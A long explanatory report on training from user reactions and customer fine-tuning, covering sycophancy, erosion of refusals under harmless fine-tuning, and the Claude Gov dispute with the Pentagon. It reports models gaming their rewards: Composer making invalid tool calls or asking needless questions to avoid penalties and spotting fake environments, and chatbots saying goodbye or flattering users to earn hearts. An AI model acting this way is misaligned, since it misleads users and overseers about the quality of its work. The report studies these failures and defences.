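Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so answers that contained a goodbye were twice as likely as average to get one. The model learned to say goodbye, in the worst cases on every turn to someone typing gibberish. This is reward gaming, also called reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. The 28% gain amounted to 28 extra hearts per 100,000 answers.

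Training on hearts also worked against safety, because users rarely give a heart to a refusal. The team tried to filter such cases out of the heart data, with little success, and then relied on the separate safety reward to prevent unsafe responses, much as OpenAI had relied on its primary signal. Safety scores fell in both versions. Han and colleagues still describe the 28% gain as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop in helpfulness. Their recommendation of the version with a weight of 0.1 is more convincing.

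### Other sources of flattery

Sycophancy has causes other than approval ratings, which may not even be the main cause in many models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in three openly documented models after each stage of training. After the models were trained on example answers, but before they were trained on preference data, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of their level after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

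*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined two behaviours separately in 13 versions of five models. Models that had only learned to predict text already gave weight to a wrong answer suggested in the question, and more so if a professor had suggested it. But they mostly kept a correct answer when the user objected, and every version with later training abandoned correct answers more often than the model it came from. Yang and colleagues found nearly the reverse, with text-prediction models abandoning correct answers more often than the finished ones. The type of objection may explain the difference, since Yang's team escalated to arguments and citations while Yao's team also tried a bare "Are you sure?"

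Neither team tested a model trained on thumbs ratings from live users, so their results do not rule out the ratings as a cause in the GPT-4o case. The results do fit OpenAI's description of an existing tendency that another signal had restrained.

Results also depend on who gives the ratings. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three datasets of human preferences and found only a weak overall preference for agreeable answers, often where the user was right. The most relevant exception comes from Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors compare answers to their own questions. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 23 percentage points. Among annotators recruited in five countries for another dataset, the more agreeable answer lost slightly more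 often than it won. These groups differed in several ways, but the gap is what one would expect if people are poor judges of answers about themselves.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a larger effect outside training. Across 14 models, placing a profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points. In its first statement, OpenAI offered more personalization as part of its response to the April update. Choosing a personality from a menu is different from showing the model a profile, but users who can adjust the model may well choose the flattery again. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), models trained to sound warmer gave wrong answers 7.6 percentage points more often, and 11 points more often when users included a belief of their own.

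### Cursor retrains every five hours

Programmers can usually judge an answer better than someone asking for reassurance, because they have to run the code. Cursor's Tab feature suggests the next edit as a programmer types, and pressing the Tab key accepts it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source imitation of Cursor's method that needs little data from the programmer. A suggestion counts as accepted if the programmer presses Tab, and as rejected if ten seconds pass or the programmer does something else.

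In September 2025 Cursor released a version of Tab trained on such reactions. It made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate, according to C# Corner's *Cursor Improves Tab Suggestions with Reinforcement Learning* (2025). If both are relative changes, programmers accepted about 1% more suggestions in total (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the benefit was fewer interruptions. That is valuable because Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

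A coding tool can easily raise its acceptance rate by suggesting only what is obvious. GitHub, which makes the rival tool Copilot, found that focusing heavily on acceptance could favour many short, simple suggestions. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes adding another target, the number of accepted characters that programmers keep. That number then rose by 20%.

Cursor has since applied the approach to Composer, a model that edits files and runs commands by itself. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a company post by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. The online course Daily Dose of Data Science dates the post to March 2026. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens, or fragments of text, from live use, converts users' responses into rewards and adjusts the model's weights. If automatic tests show no serious decline, it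 releases the new version. The Maven Smart System's cycle takes 90 days, more than 400 times as long.

In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, the share of the model's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but they came from programmers at work, and keeping an edit is better evidence of its quality than reacting to it with a heart.

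Composer also learned to game its reward. It often has to call a tool, for example to read a file, and Cursor originally discarded any example in which the call was invalid. The model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because that avoided a bad score. The failure carried no penalty, just as improper refunds carry none when a customer's test suite leaves them out. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

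In another case, part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so the model could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. This was harder to spot because clarifying questions are often desirable, and the reward set no limit on them. Cursor noticed that the rate of editing was falling sharply and changed the reward to stabilise it.

### What live feedback finds

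The best argument for training on live reactions is that developers can simulate a computer much more easily than the person using it. They can reproduce the files and commands in a coding task, but they have to guess what the programmer wanted and how that person would respond. Models can also behave differently in a simulation. Federico Cassano, research lead for Composer 2, said in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that the model sometimes detects that its environment is fake and tries tricks to get a better reward.

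Models can also game their training when no users are involved. Cursor reported reward hacking in Composer 2.5 on artificial tasks that software tests scored automatically. Jackson and colleagues argue that live use makes such cheating easier to catch. In their account, a model that cheats in a simulation simply gets a higher score, but real users with work to finish complain, so each attempt becomes a kind of bug report.

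This holds only for faults that users notice and dislike. A programmer soon discovers that Composer has stopped editing, but the café owner may enjoy the praise and not notice a problem until the rent is due. Even in code, an edit with a security hole can stay in place for years and count as a success throughout, while people who use the finished program bear the risk.

Developers can also use reactions without making them a reward. OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, and two days of public use exposed a fault that its offline tests had missed. Across ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot, the changes in hearts that its heart predictor estimated closely matched the actual changes (a correlation of 0.95), so developers could use it to compare versions before release. Staff who investigate complaints can decide that users are wrong about a particular answer,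 but a reward based on reactions counts those complaints anyway unless another term corrects for them.

OpenAI concluded that it should have listened to its human testers, but Cursor's five-hour cycle leaves little time for people to test each new version and say whether it feels off. Cursor is also exploring versions of Composer tailored to particular organisations, each of which would learn both good and bad habits from that organisation's programmers.

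## Fine-tuning experiments: what customer training does to refusals

OpenAI and Cursor trained their own models on what users did. Many developers also let customers do some training themselves by uploading examples to a fine-tuning service. The hypothetical insurer could upload 2,000 old letters, each with the request that led to it, and get back a private version of the model that writes like its claims department. The letters contain nothing harmful, and the insurer only wants to improve its letters.

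*SafeTuneBed* (Hossain, Vajpayee and Rambhatla, 2025) describes how such a service usually works. The provider trains a model to refuse harmful requests, which is expensive. When a customer uploads data, the service gives the finished model a short extra round of training on it without repeating the safety training, so the provider is assuming that the refusals will survive. If they don't, the change is purely drift, because the insurer never asked for fewer refusals and the provider never agreed to them. In Claude Gov, its model for US government agencies, Anthropic reduced refusals on purpose.

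### What harmless examples did to 138 models

The finding that harmless data can weaken refusals goes back to Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and a small open model, Llama-2-7b-Chat, on public collections of everyday instructions and answers such as Alpaca and Dolly. They tested the models on 330 harmful instructions, drawn from the uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the answers. Both models had become less safe, though training on openly harmful examples reduced safety more. The researchers worried about a school that fine-tunes a model as a tutor, trusts its original safety training and never checks whether the model is still safe.

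Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*. They made 138 retrained versions of eight open chat models with 8 to 32 billion weights. Most runs used 1,600 examples from one of five harmless datasets: Alpaca, Dolly, programming instructions, school maths problems and medical exam questions. They ran each combination three times with different random seeds, which set the chance elements of training. Two other language models then judged whether each version complied with 288 harmful requests.

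Compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points in 84 of the 138 versions. The table covers the 120 versions trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a low-compute method that commercial services typically use. LoRA trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Model | Harmful compliance before | Runs with a rise of 10 points or more | Compliance after those runs | Compliance after the other runs |
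|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 34.0–59.0% | 0.3–1.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.1% | 9 of 15 | 23.3–33.7% | 1.4–3.8% |
| Ministral-8B | 24.3% | 9 of 15 | 46.2–91.7% | 21.9–28.1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 7.3% | 4 of 15 | 18.1–23.6% | 1.7–15.3% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 1.0% | 10 of 15 | 11.8–47.6% | 0.3–8.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.4% | 7 of 15 | 13.2–35.8% | 0.7–11.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.7% | 9 of 15 | 11.1–21.9% | 0.3–2.8% |
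| Qwen3-32B | 2.1% | 9 of 15 | 13.2–21.9% | 0.3–1.0% |

The effect on refusals depended heavily on the type of data. Alpaca weakened refusals in every run, and Dolly and the programming instructions did so in most. Maths and medical exam questions mostly had little effect, although maths raised OLMo's harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points. The insurer's letters are written answers to requests, so they resemble Alpaca more than an exam.

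In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) got a larger effect from 100 Alpaca examples. They also tested Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Training on Alpaca | Harmful requests answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| 100 examples, all weights | 75.4% | 55.0% |
| 5,000 examples, all weights | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| 100 examples, LoRA | 2.4% | 68.2% |
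| 5,000 examples, LoRA | 44.8% | 65.3% |

The dramatic 75.4% figure comes from a model that had also lost much of its general knowledge. After training on 5,000 examples with all weights updated, it did barely better than guessing among four options, which a customer would surely notice. The model in the last row is more worrying because it still works. An insurer might well deploy it, and it answers almost half of the harmful requests.

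Published medical models show a similar pattern. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese conversations, compared two of them with the Qwen3 models they came from. Both scored lower on safety than their originals, the smaller with 4.50 against 5.60 and the larger with 4.85 against 6.40. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) also found that the medical families Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe were less safe than their originals, but that UltraMedical was consistently safer.

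### Several rounds in a row

A long collaboration involves more than one round of training. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B on three harmless tasks one after another: completing code, summarising German texts and answering science questions. They tried all six orders and tested each version on 240 harmful requests. On average, the share of harmful answers rose from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama and from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral.

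Both models finished worse than they started in every order, but how much worse varied widely. Llama's final rate ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%. Its rate rose to only 10.4% after science questions when they came first, but its final rate averaged 47.7% when they came last. Not every round raised the rate. In one order, Mistral's fell from 72.9% after the second task to 57.9% after the third.

In one sequence of fine-tuning rounds, the share of harmful requests that Llama answered rose from 5.8% to 30.4%, stayed at 30.4% in the second round, and then rose to 43.3%. A team that compared each version only with the previous one would have recorded no change in the second round, even though the model was already answering about five times as many harmful requests as the original. Tracking the total change requires keeping the original model and its scores.

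The same training also reduced needless refusals. Before training, Llama refused 72.4% of a set of harmless requests written to look dangerous. After the three tasks, it refused 12.3% on average. A pharmacist or a claims reviewer would call that a clear improvement, but harmful answers also increased. In this case, a single change in the weights reduced both needless refusals and useful ones, so nobody could have approved one effect without the other.

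### Why harmless examples can do harm

The simplest explanation needs only a little calculus. Training reduces a loss, a number that is high when the model does badly. Let L_c be the loss on the customer's examples and L_s the loss on safety, which is low when the model refuses what it should. The gradient ∇L_c is the direction in which changing the weights θ would raise the customer's loss fastest, so training takes a step of size η the opposite way:

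θ′ = θ − η∇L_c

For a small step, the change in the safety loss is roughly the step multiplied by the safety loss's own gradient:

L_s(θ′) ≈ L_s(θ) − η ∇L_s·∇L_c

If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, their dot product ∇L_s·∇L_c is positive, and improving the letters also improves safety. If they point in opposing directions, the dot product is negative and the safety loss goes up. For example, with η = 0.1 and a dot product of −0.5, the safety loss changes by −0.1 × −0.5 = +0.05, from 0.20 to 0.25. This can happen even if the customer's data never mentions safety, because the same weights affect both the letters and safety.

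Gradient conflict with safety makes the damage to refusals more severe, but damage can occur without much conflict. Guo, Chen and colleagues tried to keep refusals intact by choosing training examples whose gradients don't conflict with safety. After training on 100 random Alpaca examples, Llama answered 76.2% of harmful requests. After training on the 100 that one ranking method rated least conflicting, it still answered 52.7%. A different ranking method gave 66.7%, and on a version of Llama with extra safety training, that method did worse than random choice.

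In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) attribute the harm to curvature, meaning that the gradients change as the weights move. After thorough safety training, a model is near a minimum of the safety loss, where the gradient is almost zero. The dot product is then close to zero for any customer's data, so the formula above predicts no harm. But fine-tuning can start in a direction that barely changes the safety loss and then curve into one that raises it.

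Suppose only two weights matter, and both start at zero. Raising *a* improves the insurer's letters, while any change in *b* weakens refusals. The first step of training on the customer's data changes only *a*, so it looks safe. Each step adds about 0.1 to *a*, but once *a* has moved, each step also adds a hundredth of *a*'s current value to *b*. After ten steps *b* is about 0.045, and after twenty it is about 0.19, roughly four times as large. The damage to refusals grows with the square of *b*, so doubling the training makes the damage about 18 times as large.

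Springer and colleagues prove a general version of this. Under certain conditions, the damage early in training grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time, so doubling the time multiplies that minimum by 16. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen3-8B on 5,000 Dolly examples. The weights moved steadily towards those of a deliberately harmful model. The safety score first fell from about 5 to 4, then dropped below 1 even though the weights' movement had slowed. A good safety score early in training may therefore be weak evidence that the model will stay safe as training continues.

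Springer and colleagues say the degradation is "structurally inevitable" when their conditions hold. Those conditions can't always hold in practice, because 54 of the 138 versions in Cao's experiment stayed within 10 points of the original, and a few refused more than before. Springer's group also built a score to predict which datasets would do harm. It worked fairly well when they trained all the weights, but not when they used LoRA, the method customers are most likely to use.

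The size of the change to a model's weights is not enough to explain why fine-tuning makes it less safe. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) compared fine-tuning on harmless examples with equally large random changes to the weights. The fine-tuning raised the rate of unsafe answers by 14.1 points, while neither of two random changes had a detectable effect. The content of the examples seems to matter most. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025), a small Llama model was far less harmful after training on its own answers to the Alpaca and Dolly questions than after training on the answers supplied with them.

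### Where the refusal goes missing

A model that stops refusing might no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, or it might still distinguish them and answer anyway. Cao and colleagues tested this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. They fitted one to each original model and applied it unchanged to the retrained versions. Using activity from the end of the user's request, the probes still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with at least 97.7% accuracy in every version, including one that complied with 91.7% of harmful requests.

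The difference appeared later, at the last position before the answer begins. There, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to a median of 38% of its original size in the versions with weakened refusals, compared with 87% in the others. The requests that a model went on to answer had moved furthest towards the harmless side.

Cao's probes show only a correlation. Guo, Chen and colleagues came closer to showing a cause by copying the last layer's activity from a safe version of Llama into the retrained one. This restored 96.9% of the original model's preference for starting its answer with a refusal. Both results suggest that training on harmless data mostly preserves the model's ability to recognize harm but disrupts the late step that turns this recognition into a refusal.

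This is fairly good news for anyone who wants to repair or monitor a customer's model, because a probe fitted before the customer's training should keep working afterwards, at least for familiar kinds of request. But the probe at the end of the request caught only 27–51% of harmful requests from sources it had never seen, even in the original models, so it can't replace testing the model's actual responses. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado give another reason for caution. They tracked the internal direction most associated with refusal and found that the Mistral version that stayed closest to it answered 46.7% of harmful requests, while a version that had moved much further from it answered 1.0%.

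### How much the scores themselves move

Fraser and colleagues set out to study ways of protecting refusals, but first had to check whether refusals could be measured reliably. They trained the same model several times on the same data, changing only the random seed. In the worst case, a Llama model with a billion weights fulfilled 73% of 440 harmful requests with one seed and 82% with another. Testing a single model repeatedly also gave different scores. Even so, every open model they trained on the answers supplied with the Alpaca or Dolly dataset became substantially more harmful than it had been before.

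The choice of safety test can reverse a conclusion. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) reports that a Llama model trained on school maths was clearly safer than the original on one set of harmful requests and less safe on another. *SafeTune* (2026) applied seven tests to 16 combinations of model and subject, and the results also varied enough between tests to reverse a conclusion. This may be why findings on maths training conflict, though differences in training settings could also explain it. Cao and colleagues found that maths training did not affect Llama-3.1-8B's refusals, while *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports substantial damage to the same model from the same dataset. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) found that two older models gave more harmful answers after maths training.

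Most of these studies use a language model to judge whether an answer is harmful, which adds another source of error. A retrained model writes in a different style, and this may change how often the judge labels its answers harmful. To correct for this, *Lost in Refusal* also measured how the judge's verdicts changed on harmless prompts and subtracted that change. With the fine-tune at reduced strength, the remaining rise of 3.2 points was too small to distinguish from zero.

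Some claims of erosion therefore deserve more trust than others. In Cao's experiment, versions that differed only in their seed varied by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a 5-point rise in a single run is hardly evidence of erosion. Llama's jump from 0.7% to at least 34% in nine separate runs is outside that range. Because of the same noise, a provider that tests one version once and finds no change may have been lucky. A promise in the insurer's contract that refusals would not get worse would mean little unless it also specified the test, the judge and the number of runs.

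### Defences and their price

The obvious remedy is to mix safety examples into the customer's data. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 of them to the 5,000 examples for each task. Of the 500, 350 were harmful requests with refusals and 150 were harmless requests with helpful answers. They also tried using the same 500 examples only to keep the model's output close to the original model's, and then combined the two methods. The figures are averages over three of the six task orders, and the harmless requests are the ones written to look dangerous.

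| Version | Llama: harmful requests answered | Llama: harmless requests refused | Mistral: harmful requests answered | Mistral: harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 13.0% |
| Three tasks, no defence | 38.3% | 11.1% | 69.6% | 3.9% |
| Safety examples | 1.2% | 77.2% | 1.0% | 66.4% |
| Staying close to the original | 4.9% | 74.9% | 46.7% | 18.1% |
| Both methods | 1.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 60.5% |

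Training on safety examples nearly eliminated harmful answers, but it raised Mistral's refusals of harmless requests from one in eight to two in three. Keeping the model close to the original had much smaller side effects but preserved the original's faults, and Mistral still answered about half of the harmful requests. Using equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples reduced Mistral's unnecessary refusals by 11 to 15 percentage points in the two orders tested, but raised harmful answers by 1 to 6 points.

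Scores on the customer's tasks hardly differed between these versions, so an evaluation suite that covered only those tasks would miss both the harmful answers and the needless refusals. Customers would soon notice the refusals once the model was in use and complain about them, but they have much less reason to complain about the harmful answers.

Testing after each round takes little time by comparison. *SafeAnchor* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, law and code in turn, and the model's safety score fell from 91.4 to 43.6. Mixing in 10% safety data held it at 64.8. The paper's own method steers each update away from the directions that matter most for safety, tests the model on 200 harmful prompts after each subject, and briefly repairs it if refusals have dropped by more than 5%. This kept the safety score at 85.2, while the average on the customer's tasks was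 61.4 instead of 62.7. The test took about five minutes a round, and only 3 of 15 rounds needed a repair. Restricting the updates made each training step about 18% slower. The safety score averages refusals with truthfulness and lack of bias, so it doesn't show how far refusals alone recovered, and it doesn't count refusals of harmless requests.

A small number of safety examples may be enough to repair a model afterwards. Guo, Chen and colleagues brought harmful answers back to 0% with ten safety examples after the 100-example training, and with 50 after the 5,000-example training. General abilities mostly held up, though scores on one reading test fell by more than 10 points. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results are a good reason to check whether a model repaired this way has also begun to refuse ordinary questions.

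Screening the customer's data is harder, because a filter for toxic language will pass a polite letter about a dental claim. Wang and colleagues instead score each example by whether training on it would move the weights more towards a harmful model or a safe one. Guo, Chen and colleagues tested a related approach, selecting examples with little gradient conflict, but it helped only partly. Screening also means telling a customer that some of its best letters are unsuitable for reasons nobody can see by reading them.

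Developers choosing a defence have few fair comparisons to go on, so it is hard to tell which is best. Hossain and colleagues looked at 24 defences published within about a year, and more than 60% used a combination of datasets that no other defence had used.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Weaker refusals are a limited failure, because a user still has to ask for something harmful. Betley and colleagues (2025) found a stranger failure, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained a model on a single narrow task, writing insecure code, and it then misbehaved on many questions unrelated to code, according to Fraser and colleagues' summary of the experiment.

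Springer and colleagues later trained Qwen and Llama models on two other narrow datasets, one of risky financial advice and one of bad medical advice. Either dataset made the models about as willing to answer harmful requests as training on openly harmful examples did. This supports the idea that narrow data can have broad effects, but it only partly replicates Betley's work. The test measured compliance with 520 harmful requests, whereas Betley's more surprising result was misbehaviour that nobody had requested. The models were also tiny by commercial standards, with 1.7 and 3 billion weights.

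The bigger limit in applying these findings to the insurer is that all of the data was harmful. The code was insecure and the advice was bad, even if no single example would have triggered a toxicity filter. A company's records can easily contain such material by accident. Old software often has security holes, and an insurer's archive will include letters that wrongly told people they weren't covered. It is a separate question whether a modest share of such mistakes in otherwise sound data would change a model's behaviour more broadly, and an important one for any firm that trains on its own records.

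### From small open models to large commercial ones

Commercial models matter most here, and the few results on them are mixed. Fine-tuning made GPT-3.5 Turbo less safe in 2023. Two years later, Fraser and colleagues used OpenAI's own service to train GPT-4o-mini on Alpaca and Dolly. On average, the retrained versions fulfilled fewer harmful requests than the original, though they also produced some abusive answers of a kind the original never gave. According to OpenAI's log, the service spent about 13 minutes checking each new model against its usage policies before releasing it. Fraser and colleagues reasonably conclude that OpenAI had added safeguards, but nobody outside the company can tell whether the training left the refusals intact or OpenAI restored them afterward.

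GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024 and is far weaker than the models the leading labs sell now. Evidence on the effect of model size is mixed. Among the Qwen3 models that Cao and colleagues trained with LoRA, the highest rate of harmful compliance was 33.7% for the model with 8 billion weights and 21.9% for the one with 32 billion, which suggests that larger models keep their refusals better. But among the Qwen3-based medical models, the larger one's refusals weakened more. Cao and colleagues also leave out reinforcement learning, which Cursor uses, and make no claims about models that reason before they answer.

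The longest sequences in these experiments had three rounds, while the insurer asks for changes every week. Three rounds are too few to tell whether the damage would level off, keep growing or come and go as it did with Mistral. A customer can avoid repeated rounds of training on the same model by starting again from the developer's original each time and training on all its examples so far. But the dataset then grows with every round, and Llama's rate of harmful answers under LoRA rose from 2.4% with 100 examples to 44.8% with 5,000.

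The general finding probably carries over, but the percentages almost certainly don't. The finding has appeared in many model families and with several kinds of training, and the explanations for it don't depend on a model being small. What happens to a customer's model depends heavily on whether somebody tests and repairs it before release. A provider that runs the training on its own servers can do this for every customer, as OpenAI apparently does. When a company downloads an open model and trains it on its own machines to write better letters, the developer never sees the result, so only the company can test whether the training also changed what the model refuses.

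## Claude Gov: a model adapted for the Pentagon and the dispute over its limits

Anthropic weakened some of its model's refusals on purpose, unlike in the fine-tuning experiments, where they weakened unintentionally. The company's main product is Claude, a family of large language models, and Claude Gov is the version it builds for US agencies that handle national security secrets. In June 2025 Anthropic announced that Claude Gov would refuse less often when working with classified information. Eight months later the company would not give up two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, and the Pentagon declared it a supply chain risk. Those limits were terms of a contract, while the refusals came from the model's training.

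### Fewer refusals for people with clearance

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon began using Claude Gov through other companies' platforms in March 2025. These dates come from the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin's ruling in one of the two lawsuits that followed the dispute. Lin decided mostly against the government, but her description of the product relies on facts the government did not contest.

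Much less is public about how Anthropic changed the model. The main source is its short announcement, *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025). The company wrote that it built the models from "direct feedback from our government customers", that they handle intelligence documents, cybersecurity data and certain languages better, and that they "refuse less when engaging with classified information". It did not say which refusals it removed, which agency complained about them or how it made the change.

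Making the model refuse classified material less often sounds sensible. Someone who pastes a secret document into a public chatbot usually shouldn't have it, so there is reason to make a public model refuse. But analysts with security clearances read such documents as part of their job, and a refusal on a classified network protects no one. If that is all Anthropic changed, it fixed a constraint that was too broad.

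In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) was using the commercial version of Claude, which lacked such an adaptation and refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic then worked with the government and its own partners to make the model usable for the CDC's work. Lin did not describe the prompts. But Anthropic has blocked Claude from helping to make biological weapons, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the appeals ruling in the other lawsuit. People who study dangerous germs can easily ask questions that resemble a weapon-maker's.

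It is harder to tell what else changed along with Claude Gov's refusals. When Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained a Llama model on three harmless tasks, it refused far fewer innocent requests but also answered more harmful ones. Anthropic can test for such side effects, and it stated that Claude Gov "underwent the same rigorous safety testing as all of our Claude models", but it published no scores with the announcement. Even if Claude Gov passed, tests for a general-purpose model may not cover the mistakes that matter most in intelligence work, such as overstating the evidence against a suspect.

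Claude also has a constitution, a document describing the values and character that Anthropic trains it to have. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, says this training makes Claude weigh helpfulness against avoiding harm and respect values such as privacy and political freedom. Anthropic published a new version in January 2026, written for its general-access models, and acknowledged that some of its specialised models do not fully fit it. Claude Gov is presumably one of these. Lin found that it shares some of the commercial model's protections, so part of the same training probably carries over, but outsiders can't tell how much.

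Anthropic loosened other protections on Claude Gov besides the refusals. The federal court for the Northern District of California described three layers of protection on the commercial model and how they differ on Claude Gov.

| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | Ordinary refusals | Fewer refusals with classified information |
| Monitoring software | Detects harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervenes | Records risk scores for prompts but cannot intervene |
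| Usage policy | General restrictions | Fewer restrictions; permits foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection |

The difference in monitoring may matter more than the difference in refusals. If the commercial model starts to answer a request it should have declined, separate software may still stop it. On Claude Gov, that software only records a score, which Anthropic can't see.

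### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The usage policy for Pentagon work already prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at the time. After vetting the company for 18 months, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the limits were in force.

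The conflict began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every restriction on use and accept a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. From 4 December to 4 March, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, emailed each other arguments and draft clauses. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

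Amodei (2026) gave different reasons for the two prohibitions in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. (The Pentagon now calls itself the Department of War.) He accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but argued that today's AI was too unreliable to run them. He had offered to work with the Pentagon to make it more reliable, but the Pentagon had not accepted. This limit could therefore expire as the technology improves.

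The argument about surveillance was mostly political. US agencies can buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei considered such surveillance incompatible with democratic values even where it was legal. In the negotiations, he also raised the technical concern that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

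Anthropic knows better than almost anyone whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets, but it has no comparable expertise in how far surveillance law should go, which Congress and the courts normally decide. The Pentagon's complaint about a supplier making policy is therefore stronger against the surveillance limit than against the targeting limit. But the people whose records an agency might buy had no part in the negotiation, and Anthropic was the only party asking for a limit on their behalf.

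On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and told him that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" and that Anthropic's concerns were understandable. But he said that the Pentagon had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. He pointed out that one threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

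At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade all military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed him to impose that ban. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. The war with Iran, in which US forces used Claude, began the next morning.

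Michael finished a four-page memorandum on the risk afterwards, on 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On the morning of 4 March, the day Anthropic received its letter, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here". In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei promised to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost, with support from Anthropic's engineers, for as long as the transition took and the government allowed it.

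### What each side wanted to control

The government's best argument is that a commander who has planned an operation around a tool needs to know it will work, and a supplier that can object to lawful uses makes this less certain. Thayer (2026), who filed a court brief supporting the government, defended the designation in these terms in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a vendor that supplies something essential and "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Trump and Hegseth also made a democratic argument, along with a lot of insults. Voters can remove a president who misuses the armed forces, but not Anthropic's chief executive.

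Michael added in his memorandum that the risk had grown as the talks went on. By his account, Anthropic first insisted on terms stricter than the law, then asked for an "approval role" in operations and became hostile in the press, and finally its leaders questioned a use of Claude during a military operation. At the appeal hearing in May, the government's lawyer spoke of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). This fear is plausible, because a company that refuses two uses this year may well refuse a third when its models can do more.

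Anthropic replied that it had never sought a role in military decisions. Amodei wrote that the company had never objected to a particular operation and that, as far as it knew, the two limits had not slowed the armed forces' adoption of Claude. The limits covered broad areas of use and left all other decisions to the military.

Michael's declarations to the court complicate that answer. He traced the "approval role" to a meeting on 4 December at which, he said, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call them in real time to authorise an exception to one of the limits. Lin read this as an offer to be flexible, and it probably was one. But if an officer has to phone a supplier in the middle of an operation, the supplier has a say in that operation until the call ends. The Pentagon could have planned more easily around a prohibition with no exceptions, though it would have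 been even less willing to accept one.

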